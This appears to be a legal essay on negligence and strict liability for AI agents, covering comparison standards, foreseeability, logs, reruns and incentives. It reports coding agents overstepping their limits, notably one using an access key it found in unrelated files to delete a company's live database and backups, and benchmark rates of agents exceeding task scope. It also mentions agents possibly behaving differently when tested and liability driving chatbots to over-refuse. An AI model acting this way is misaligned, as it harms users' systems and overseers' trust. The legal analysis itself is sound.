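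The probabilities may be easier to estimate for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent can be rerun. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns an agent from a chosen step and measures how the range of outcomes changes. If the agent hacked the bank in 100 of 1,000 reruns, a court would have some evidence for the 0.10 probability. But the court would also need to know what the developer should have expected before release, without having seen the failure. Replays also cannot show how a user would have reacted to a warning. When several agents work together, it may even be debatable which step caused the harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a failure can have several plausible explanations instead of one root cause.

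No experiment can measure N, which determines how much a precaution's cost excuses the developer for not taking it. A cost of 20 reduces the developer's blame by 80% if N is 25, but by only 2% if N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the choice of N "somewhat subjective" and expect it to vary with the situation.

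## What is the right comparison for an agent that does many kinds of work?

Before a court can divide the blame for an accident, it has to decide how each party should have behaved. It can compare a driverless car with the millions of people who drive. But an AI agent may spend one afternoon fixing a program, answering a customer's complaint and tidying a company's stored files. Few people do all of that work, and nobody has recorded how often people make mistakes in many of the separate tasks.

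A court could compare the agent with a sensible layperson, a professional in the field, other AI systems, or a safer version that the developer could feasibly have supplied. Lawyers disagree even about systems with a single purpose. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019) reports that one lawyer compared IBM's Watson, when used in medicine, to a consulting physician, and two others compared it to a medical student. A hospital acts on a consultant's advice but checks a student's, so the choice of comparison affects both how good Watson has to be and how closely its users have to watch it.

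### A reasonable algorithm

Like Abbott, Chagal-Feferkorn objects that the law treats the same mistake differently depending on whether a person or a program made it. She wants courts to hold software that replaces human judgment to a "reasonable algorithm" standard, modelled on the reasonable person.

Her *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021) examines what that standard would contain. She concludes that courts can generally apply reasonableness to self-learning systems, using a standard that accounts for how human and algorithmic decisions differ.

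Accounting for those differences could help or hurt a developer. Missing a log entry is harder to excuse in a program that can read a million of them than in a person. But a developer might ask a court to excuse a program for lacking the common sense that any adult has. Courts have seldom made that kind of allowance for unusual people.

### Children, beginners and experts

Children are the main exception to the reasonable person test, as Rane notes. Courts usually compare a ten-year-old with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. There is less reason to make a similar allowance for a machine that is still improving. People can see that they are dealing with a child and take extra care, but an agent may write just as fluently when it is about to make a bad mistake. American courts also generally withdraw the allowance when a child does something dangerous that adults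 normally do, such as driving. Running a company's live computer systems is an adult activity in much the same sense. Rane adds that a history of erratic behaviour does not excuse a person, and should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it.

The standard of care makes no allowance for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, even though her friend knew she was a learner. By analogy, a developer can't excuse an agent's mistakes with databases by showing that it has always been bad at them, since that is a reason not to give it database work. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, lists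 "choosing the right system for the right task and skills" among the duties of anyone who operates such technology.

Experts have to use what they know. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that courts take account of any skills and knowledge a person has beyond those of most people.

These rules would demand a lot of an agent that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. If it can find security flaws that almost no engineer would spot, a court could expect it to use that ability. It would also have to match a competent person at the tasks it does badly, so its skill at programming would not make up for carelessly deleting something.

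*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that large developers may stop building useful specialised agents if the rule for experts holds those agents to a higher standard than general-purpose agents doing the same work. A court could avoid this by tying the standard to the task. An agent that prepares tax returns would then have to prepare them competently whether its developer sold it as a tax specialist or as a general assistant.

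### Human helpers first, then machines

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies starts from the idea that a business should not escape liability by replacing a human helper with a machine. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, the hospital should pay as it would for a surgeon's mistake, even if the hospital itself took every possible care.

Once machines prevent harm better than people do, the experts would compare the robot with similar technology on the market. Suppose the robot's cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made. The hospital's liability then depends on whether it should have bought a better robot, as it would with an X-ray machine. The experts reached no final conclusion about the right benchmark, but they found this answer the most convincing.

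The proposal works well when one number, such as the length of a cut, captures the performance that matters. But an agent may do better than people overall and worse at one thing. Suppose that in 10,000 maintenance jobs, human engineers cause ten serious failures, one of which is a deleted database. An agent causes five in the same number of jobs, but three are deleted databases, and every rival agent has the same record. Because the agent outperforms people overall, the proposal would compare it with its rivals, and its deletions would look normal. This comparison was meant to be stricter than the human one, but here it is more lenient. Courts could prevent this by keeping the human standard as a minimum for each task.

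*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) favors comparing AI agents with humans for now. Judges apply a standard such as reasonable care by imagining themselves in the defendant's position, which they can't do with an AI. In a few fields, such as reading medical scans, regulators could measure performance and set a minimum. Most work has no agreed measure, so the paper suggests that an AI should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, judged using evidence from people who do that work.

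Courts already know how to hear evidence from engineers and accountants, which is the advantage of this comparison. It is less clear what "the same situation" means for a machine that reads thousands of files and acts within seconds. The agent will often look careless next to an engineer who has an afternoon to think, but an engineer with nine seconds would probably have made mistakes too. Unless the job was urgent, it is fairer to compare the agent with the engineer who has the afternoon, because nobody had to let the agent act so fast.

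### When the doctors use the model too

Comparing a machine with professionals becomes harder once the professionals rely on the machine. Abbott expects courts eventually to judge people by what a computer would have done. In *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (2020), a review of Abbott's book, Conklin gives the example of a doctor who could be liable for not using AI to find a tumour, even if most doctors would have missed it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the standard for professionals shifts as a profession adopts a tool. Doctors who want to avoid liability will therefore adopt the tool.

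Ramakrishnan describes a consequence of this that he calls the baseline problem. Suppose unaided doctors miss ten tumours in a hundred, model M misses four, and a newer rival misses two. Once nearly all doctors use M and accept its answers, they miss four as well. A court that compares M with doctors is then comparing M with itself, so it can never find M negligent, even though the rival misses fewer tumours. A patient whose tumour M missed would have to sue her own doctor, who did what nearly every other doctor does.

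The court could compare M with the old record of unaided doctors, but M would keep passing that test however far it fell behind its rival. Comparing M with the rival makes more sense, and a court could probably do that for a model that only reads scans.

### Which other agents?

General-purpose agents are harder to compare with human workers. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. No human job covers everything the assistant does. In another of his examples, TikTok has been banned, and a user asks a coding agent to build a near-perfect replacement. The agent fills the site with illegal pornography that it generated. There is no meaningful error rate for people doing that task either.

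It is also hard to say which other AI systems belong in the comparison, and Ramakrishnan finds no principled answer. He asks whether the class should include only models with the same architecture, or only those using the same amount of computing power while they work. He also asks whether it should include models doing the same task or many tasks, and whether it should cover models alone or together with the software around them. If a different company supplied that software, he sees no reason why its work should set the standard for the model's developer.

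Test results for coding agents suggest that the answers would matter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each instruction was worded in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague. An agent "overstepped" if it acted on the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Coding software and model | Overstepped | Asked the user instead of acting |
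|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Codex, for example, overstepped in 32.6% of runs. That is slightly worse than the same model in different software and clearly worse than Claude Code, another company's coding tool, but better than the average of the other four, 33.4%. A lawyer on either side could therefore choose a comparison group that favors their client.

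The surrounding software also changed what a model did when it held back. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so a court that looked only at the model would miss part of the reason for an accident. The type of task mattered even more, with agents exceeding the proper scope in 16.0% of runs on software release tasks and 77.2% on server and monitoring tasks.

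The baseline problem is most serious for anyone who wants to judge agents by numbers alone. Diamantis's combined rate, for instance, requires a court to identify who else does the same kind of work. The problem is less serious for a court judging a single act, because jurors often decide, without an error rate, what a careful person would have done in a situation none of them has seen before. Ramakrishnan accepts that it could be straightforward to call an agent's act wrongful when the agent hires a hitman. He thinks carelessness is harder to identify when a model produces an answer, such as a diagnosis, without intelligible reasoning. A coding agent that issues a series of commands gives a court more to judge.

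### The deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account, as relayed by Botcrawl, the agent ran into a problem with login details while working on a test version of the system. It searched files unrelated to its task, found an access key for the cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete the wrong storage volume. The same command wiped the backups, and the service was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

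A court would first have to decide whether lost data counts as damage. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would allow compensation if, for example, a contract provided for it or the deletion interfered with a property right in the equipment that stored the data. PocketOS may not have had such a right, because it kept its data with a cloud provider. But suppose the court accepts the loss as damage and the founder's account is accurate.

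| Compared with | What the court would consider | Likely verdict on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible layperson | She would have asked before using a key that nobody had given her, but might not have known the backups were at risk | Careless to delete, but not for overlooking the backups |
| A competent engineer | He would have checked what the volume contained and where the backups were | Careless on both counts |
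| Other coding agents | They often act on the wrong target when instructions are unclear | Perhaps not careless |
| A safer version | It would have stopped for approval before an irreversible deletion | The developer was careless if the approval step was worth its cost |

The layperson is a better comparison than she first appears, because she can recognise some of the worst mistakes without technical knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Anyone who understood the word "freeze" would have known not to delete it. But a layperson is little help with mistakes that only an engineer could see, such as overlooking where the backups are.

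Engineers delete live databases too. One of the incidents behind Ji and colleagues' tests was the 2017 deletion of the software company GitLab's database. PocketOS therefore could not prove its case just by showing that the database was gone. The standard is no lower, because a competent engineer who deletes the wrong volume without checking is also careless.

Comparing the agent with other coding agents gives the worst result. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained, and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or live systems and nobody could undo it. A careful person becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, which is the central idea of the Hand formula. These agents hardly did, so a court that compared them with one another would treat that failing as normal. In these tests, the agents worked without human approval and from deliberately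 vague instructions, and two of the three models were small. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tested more recent coding agents, found that they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks.

Comparing the agent with a safer version shows which companies could have prevented the loss. Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to be more cautious, Cursor could have required approval for deletions, and Railway could have kept backups where the same command could not reach them. PocketOS itself could have stored the key somewhere safer.

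### Asking only about precautions

A court that asks only which precautions were worth their cost may not need a comparison class. Ramakrishnan wants courts to focus on the developer's care in this way, and Yao's list of safeguards serves a similar purpose. Hand took the same approach to the tugs' missing radios.

Suppose customers' agents delete stored data from live systems 500,000 times a year. One deletion in 25,000 is a mistake, and the average mistake costs $150,000, so the yearly loss is $3 million. The developer could make users type the name of whatever the agent is about to delete. This would take 50 cents' worth of their time each time, or $250,000 a year. If it caught half the mistakes, it would save $1.5 million. A developer that left out this step would be careless, regardless of how other agents behaved. After the Replit incident, the developer would also have difficulty calling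 the danger unforeseeable.

The estimate that users would catch half the mistakes needs evidence. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, but some users probably approve them without reading, which is a reason for an agent to ask only before actions that nobody can undo.

Typing a name is a separate step, so its burden can be estimated on its own. The burden of more training is much harder to estimate. Suppose the developer could spend another $40 million on making the model more cautious. The training might prevent some deletions, but it would also change how the model handles refunds, medical questions and thousands of other tasks, perhaps making it worse at some of them. Nobody could calculate the benefit with much confidence. A court would be tempted to ask how much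 training other developers do, but it would then be relying on a comparison class again, and this one would be a handful of companies that may all be doing too little.

Human performance also matters when a court asks whether the developer should have offered the agent for this work at all. In the example, ten wrong deletions a year remain even after users start typing names. If engineers doing the same work would make 40 such mistakes, the agent prevents $4.5 million of losses a year. If they would make only two, it adds $1.2 million, and the developer needs to show that the labour it saves is worth more than that.

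*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument is relevant to whether to release an agent, but it does not justify leaving out a $250,000 check that saves $1.5 million.

Judging precautions may also leave the victims of those ten remaining deletions without compensation, even where an employer would have had to pay for the same mistake by an employee. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted to avoid this difference between human and machine helpers.

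Developers need a standard for the agent's conduct in any case, because they must decide how it should behave before releasing it. Ramakrishnan accepts that training a model to take reasonable care may be sensible, since the developer's own duty may require it. A developer who trains a database agent this way still has to decide whether to test it against a trainee or a senior engineer.

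## How would a court find that an agent's conduct was careless?

A trial involves more than choosing a comparison, because the victim also has to prove what the agent did and persuade a jury that somebody should have prevented it. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and he dies. Suppose his family sues the agent's developer.

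### Did anyone have to foresee it?

The developer will probably argue that nobody could have predicted what happened, perhaps because the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way that no test had produced. This defence is poor if the developer only had to foresee that a scheduling agent might delay an urgent patient, but the family will probably lose if the developer had to foresee the particular chain of events.

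American courts can consider foreseeability at three stages. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was connected closely enough to the harm to be its proximate cause.

When deciding breach, most state courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

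For proximate cause, the injury must be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. Juries look more closely at the details here, but courts have found the harm foreseeable even in some strange accidents. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, an engine ran around a circular track after one collision and injured a passenger in a second collision. In another case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Harm from a scheduling mistake that delays an urgent operation is much less strange.

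The family could have more trouble at the duty stage. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the area of foreseeable danger. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty to everyone and that courts should consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause.

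States still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty stage. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it, while New York's courts examine the facts of each case. A judge who takes New York's approach might accept the developer's account and dismiss the family's claim before a jury heard it. Kentucky abandoned a similar approach partly because its judges were dismissing too many claims.

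Abungu wants such courts to treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from someone misusing a developer's autonomous agent, or from the agent malfunctioning or pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The proposal would not cover purely financial losses. The family would still have to prove breach and causation.

The main argument for holding a company liable even when nobody could predict what its agent would do is that developers chose the unpredictability. Decision trees and rule-based programs are easier to understand, but developers usually prefer large neural networks because they are more accurate and can do more. Developers also choose to train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and lets the model find its own way of achieving them. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for a company to benefit from these choices and then escape liability because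 of them. The fact that rivals build models the same way does not excuse the company, since a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

This argument is stronger for some agents than for others. A hospital could schedule operations with a program whose rules people can read, so a developer that used a neural network instead accepted some avoidable unpredictability. But nobody knows how to build a general coding agent out of decision trees, so a developer that wants to offer one has to use an opaque model.

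The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of the duty stage because people cannot take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that the jury will still consider foreseeability later, and that a broader duty could encourage developers to use more transparent designs.

The broad category would cause trouble if juries also used it to decide breach, because almost any accident is foreseeable when it is described only as a "malfunction". To decide whether the developer was careless, jurors need a description that suggests a precaution, such as "the agent may lower a patient's priority when his test results are missing". Yao adds that foreseeing harm in general does not help a court divide the fault among several parties. However, a simpler reason to favour Abungu's proposal at the duty stage is that a judge who dismisses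 the case that early will never find out whether an easy check would have saved the patient.

### What the logs show

The family's best evidence of what happened will probably be the agent's log. It might show that the agent opened the patient's file, found no recent test results and moved him down the list without alerting anyone. It might also show what people did, such as a nurse closing a warning without reading it. In a case like *Mata v. Avianca*, Yao would have the court check whether the lawyers had asked ChatGPT to verify its own invented citations instead of looking them up.

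Agents that run for weeks leave messier records. For the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer, Yao expects investigators to need configuration files, scheduled tasks, draft posts, publication times and records of switches between models. Several companies may hold parts of this evidence, and piecing it together is even harder when agents delegate work to one another.

A log is weaker evidence of why an agent did something. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but the model generates that text too, and it may leave out whatever led to the decision. The log also won't contain the developer's test results, earlier complaints or discussions about whether to release the agent. The family needs those to prove that the developer was careless, and will have to demand them from the company before the trial.

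The company may also control the log, which could be the main evidence against it. If records are missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court infer that complete records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove it was not at fault. This would apply even if the company had never kept proper logs.

That goes further than current law in US federal courts. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, jurors may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule also covers only records that the party should have preserved for litigation. A company that never recorded its agent's actions has lost no records, so the rule gives it little reason to start recording them.

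There is some precedent for helping a victim who cannot get the evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), which Abungu cites, two hunters fired at the same time and a shot hit their companion in the eye. The companion could not tell who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not. But a court should infer only what the missing records could have shown. If they would have shown only whether the nurse saw a warning, their absence is no reason to presume that the developer skipped its tests.

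### Running the agent again

Engineers can rerun an agent many times with the same model, instructions and patient records, then change one fact and run it again. This comes much closer to replaying the original decision with one fact changed than a court could get with a surgeon.

Suppose the family says the developer should have told the agent to treat missing test results as urgent. The agent moves the patient down the list in 180 of 1,000 reruns without that instruction and in 20 of 1,000 reruns with it. If the instruction causes no new failures, it would have prevented 160 of the 180 failures, or 89%. The family only has to show that the instruction would more likely than not have prevented this failure.

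If p is the failure rate without the precaution and q is the rate with it, the chance that the precaution would have prevented a given failure is

(p − q) / p

The chance that the precaution would have prevented a given failure is more than one half only if the precaution cuts the failure rate by more than half. If the instruction had reduced the failures from 180 to 120, that chance would be one in three. The family would lose on causation, even though leaving out an instruction so easy to add was plainly careless.

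Reruns can also help show what the developer should have discovered. If the agent fails 18% of the time with patients like this one, 20 tests would have had a 98% chance of exposing the problem. If it fails once in 1,000 times, the same tests would have had a 2% chance.

These results describe how the agent tends to behave, and no number of reruns can establish what it would have done that morning. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the hospital may have failed to save the records as they were. Other systems the agent used have to be simulated. An agent might also behave more carefully if it can tell it is being tested.

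Either side could also manipulate the results by choosing which facts to change. If an engineer changes the patient's diagnosis but leaves his old medication in the file, the agent may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the new diagnosis. Each side could also try hundreds of changes and present only those that help its case. A court could reduce this problem by making both sides use the same saved copy and agree on the changes before anyone sees the results.

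### When the accident is the evidence

Sometimes a victim can't find out what the defendant did wrong. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He had no evidence of what the people inside had done. The court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

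An older American version requires that the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's exclusive control. Ramakrishnan thinks this is little help with AI models, because control does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A newer version applies when this type of accident ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position were negligent. He would build on the newer version and let a victim get the case to a jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence that the developer was careless.

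He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself meets both definitions. The hospital agent meets only the second, because it did nothing like a crime, but patients expect that a scheduling system won't move a critically ill person down the list by mistake.

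Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it was careful. The table compares both versions with ordinary negligence and strict liability, assuming the victim has proved that the malfunction caused the injury.

| Rule | Neither side has other evidence of the developer's care | All the evidence of care is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Judge dismisses the claim | Developer wins |
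| Malfunction proposal | Jury may decide either way | Developer wins |
| Stronger version | Victim wins | Victim wins |
| Strict liability | Victim wins | Victim wins |

One reason for the proposal is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work at the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models often depend on those companies for access.

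One objection is that victims would have less reason to investigate. Lawsuits can expose a company's safety failures, and the bad publicity may deter the company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Victims would also still have reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can lead to punitive damages.

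He considers a clear malfunction powerful evidence of negligence, but whether it is depends on how much more often careless developers' agents malfunction than careful developers' agents do. Suppose careful developers' agents handle 80% of hospital scheduling and careless developers' agents handle the rest. If the careless developers' agents make a particular scheduling mistake 50 times as often, they account for about 93% of those mistakes. If they make it only twice as often, they account for 33%, and a jury should not infer carelessness from the mistake alone. These percentages stay the same however rare the mistake is overall.

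Known precautions probably prevent nearly all accidents with falling barrels. They may not prevent nearly all invented facts in long answers, since even careful developers have not managed to stop their models from making things up. The proposal therefore suits failures that known precautions nearly eliminate, and a court would need some evidence about those precautions to identify such failures.

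### Standards that come before the accidents

The family's expert may also point to a published technical standard under which a doctor must approve changes to urgent operations. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat such standards mainly as evidence, so lawyers often argue about whether jurors should hear about them. Their survey covers 107 cases found through keyword searches. They used ChatGPT to help look for patterns and draft the analysis, which they then revised. They present the results as a list of questions courts are likely to ask, and do not claim to have found general rules.

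One of those questions is whether a standard published after the harm can count as evidence. Suppose the patient died in March and the standard came out in September. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a later publication does not necessarily show what people knew earlier. But courts may admit later standards to show that a safer design was feasible. The family could use the September document to show that an approval step was possible in March, but would need other evidence that the developer should have thought of it.

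Courts also consider whom a standard applies to. Some have refused to let victims suing a machine's manufacturer use workplace rules written for employers. An AI developer might similarly argue that a standard on supervising agents applies only to hospitals.

As long as outside standards are scarce, the most specific standard in court may be the developer's own safety policy. If the policy required tests with incomplete patient records and the developer skipped them, the family can use that as evidence of negligence. This gives companies some reason to write vague policies. Courts weaken this incentive by not treating a violation of internal policy as conclusive proof of negligence.

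Whether a defendant can use industry standards as evidence also depends on the legal theory. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer could not defend its design against a strict liability claim by showing that it followed industry standards. The same evidence would usually be relevant in a negligence case.

An official-looking AI standard could impress jurors even if nobody has shown that following it prevents accidents. Hurwitz and Lu compare this problem to the arrival of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen first demonstrated in 1895. Doctors worried that jurors would trust the pictures too much, but by 1897 courts were admitting them, with experts to explain them.

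Early AI standards are good evidence that experts had recognised a danger by the time the standards were published, but much weaker evidence that the recommended precautions are enough, because there are few accidents to learn from.

### How jurors share out blame

If a nurse was supposed to check the agent's list and also missed the mistake, experiments suggest that jurors might blame her more than the agent. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine share the driving and the car kills a pedestrian. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup driver failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in a study of 786 people and 13 points in another of 382.

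People seemed to blame the machine less when it had a human partner. When the machine was the main driver, its average blame rating for the same mistake was 57 with a human backup and 68 with another machine as backup. People rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine do not explain the difference.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally, with average ratings of 53 and 50. A third study, in which 586 people judged drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, also found no significant difference. Awad and colleagues concluded that if regulation were left to juries, they might be too lenient towards the makers of cars with shared control.

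These were brief stories about cars that few people had used in 2018, and participants gave their ratings without hearing evidence or talking to other jurors. But Carro and Lagnado found a difference in the same direction in their 2026 bank-hacking experiment. So the hospital developer's lawyers would have good reason to talk about the nurse.

Jurors also have to decide how much care is reasonable. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the law professor Kevin Tobia asked people for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things. The amounts they called reasonable tended to lie between the average and the ideal. People seem to consider both how things are and how they should be when they judge what is reasonable.

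Evidence about other agents could therefore change what jurors expect, even if the judge tells them that common practice is not conclusive. If they hear that every scheduling agent on the market misplaces one urgent patient in 500, they may accept a worse record than they otherwise would. Arbel's experiments also suggest that people care more about what others do than about what a precaution costs. The family's lawyer might persuade more jurors by showing them one rival agent that asks a doctor before moving an urgent patient than by working through the Hand formula.

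## Does negligence give better incentives than strict liability?

Making the hospital agent's developer pay without proof of carelessness would spare the patient's family most of these arguments. It would also change what developers build and sell, because they would expect to pay for every accident rather than only those caused by carelessness. Supporters of negligence and of strict liability disagree mostly about whether that change would be for the better.

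### Care and activity

Economists separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) uses the example of driving, where even careful drivers hit some pedestrians. If drivers pay only when they are careless, liability gives a careful driver no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when he decides whether to go for a drive. If drivers pay for every injury they cause, he will go only when the drive is worth more to him than the expected harm.

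Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets this out as a model. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions each time it does a task, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care, x*, minimises

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability the firm pays both parts, so it chooses x*. Under negligence it also chooses x*, provided that courts set the standard there, because meeting the standard costs less than falling short and paying for accidents. But each extra task costs the firm a different amount under the two rules:

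- strict liability: x* + p(x*) × h
- negligence: x*

A firm takes on tasks until the next one would cost more than it is worth to the firm. Under negligence, the firm ignores the harm from accidents that happen despite due care, so it takes on too many tasks. The problem gets worse as that harm increases.

In this hypothetical example, an agent finds and repairs security flaws in free software. Its developer earns 40 cents per repair before safety costs. Occasionally, a repair breaks a stranger's computer system.

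| Precautions | Cost per repair | Expected harm per repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Automatic test | 10 cents | 50 cents | 60 cents |
| Automatic test and human reviewer | 30 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |

The test is worth its cost, but the reviewer isn't, because he costs another 20 cents and prevents only 10 cents of harm. Under either rule, a developer that keeps the agent running will use only the test. The developer then earns 30 cents per repair, and strangers still suffer 50 cents of expected harm.

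Whether the agent should keep working depends on how much the repairs help people who use the software and pay the developer nothing.

| | Others gain 40 cents | Others gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result per repair | 20 cents gained | 20 cents lost |
| Developer under negligence | Earns 30 cents and continues | Earns 30 cents and continues |
| Developer under strict liability | Loses 20 cents and stops | Loses 20 cents and stops |

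Strict liability ends a useful service in the left-hand column, and negligence lets a harmful one continue in the right-hand column.

The mistake under strict liability arises only because the developer can't charge the people who benefit. If they were its customers, it could raise its price by 20 cents to cover the compensation, and they would still come out ahead. Shavell expects taxi firms to raise their fares in this way under strict liability, so that people would take only the rides that were worth the higher fare.

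Negligence works better when the victims are customers who understand the risk. In Shavell's example, diners consider the chance of food poisoning when deciding whether to eat out, so restaurants don't sell too many meals. If diners underestimate that chance, they eat out too often. The activity argument for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to strangers and to users who don't realise how often an agent fails.

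Victims also decide how much risk to run. When drivers pay for every accident, a careful pedestrian has no reason to walk less along busy roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can lead both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right amount of driving and walking.

### The case for strict liability

The law professor David Vladeck argued in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that the makers of driverless cars should pay for crashes that nobody can explain. He reasoned that the victims have done nothing wrong, the makers can spread the cost across everyone who buys a car, and both sides avoid an expensive search for a fault. He also thought predictable liability costs might be better for innovation.

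Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that AI developers create risks for other people and do not bear the cost. Strict liability would make them pay, which would give them a reason to reduce those risks in whatever way is cheapest. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

His best argument is that strict liability encourages developers to invent new precautions. A developer can usually meet the standard of reasonable care by following established safety practices, but no one knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident, so it saves money if it discovers a better method. Shavell makes a related point about precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks his mirror. A court can't include mirror checks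 in the standard of care, but a driver who pays for every crash still has a reason to make them.

American law already applies strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The tiger's owner is liable if it bites someone, however carefully he locked the cage.

### The case for negligence

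Abbott and Diamantis both want liability rules to encourage safer machines, and both would reward a developer for beating a benchmark accident rate. This gives a developer that narrowly misses the benchmark a strong reason to improve. Under Diamantis's test, however, a developer whose accident rate is already well below the benchmark gains nothing from preventing more injuries, whereas under strict liability it would save money on each injury it prevented.

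Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for a different reason, which is that general-purpose models do a lot of good that their developers cannot charge for. He worries less about developers closing down than about the many small decisions they make when training a model. Suppose people ask a chatbot which doses of a common medicine are safe. Most of them want to avoid an overdose, but a few may want to take one. If the developer must pay whenever an answer contributes to self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often, because it pays for the harm but earns nothing extra for the poisonings its answers prevent.

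Strict liability could also lead a developer to sell chatbots to businesses rather than the public, even if the public would benefit more, because some members of the public who use them have serious mental health problems. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market.

Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. In the software example, paying 40 cents for each useful repair and nothing for the others would lead to the right decision in both columns. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the chatbot says about medicine, because the developer would collect it whether or not the chatbot answered. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer. He thinks this would take much expertise and is unlikely to happen.

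He also disputes a claim he attributes to Weil, that negligence covers only missing precautions, not the decision to go ahead with an activity. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that a club should not play at all on a ground where cricket creates a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour it cannot predict or prevent.

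That is a good answer for the release of a dangerous model, but it does little about the repair agent, which causes harm 50 cents at a time. A jury is unlikely to call one well-tested repair careless, just as it would not blame a careful driver for taking a longer route to the shops.

### Where product liability falls

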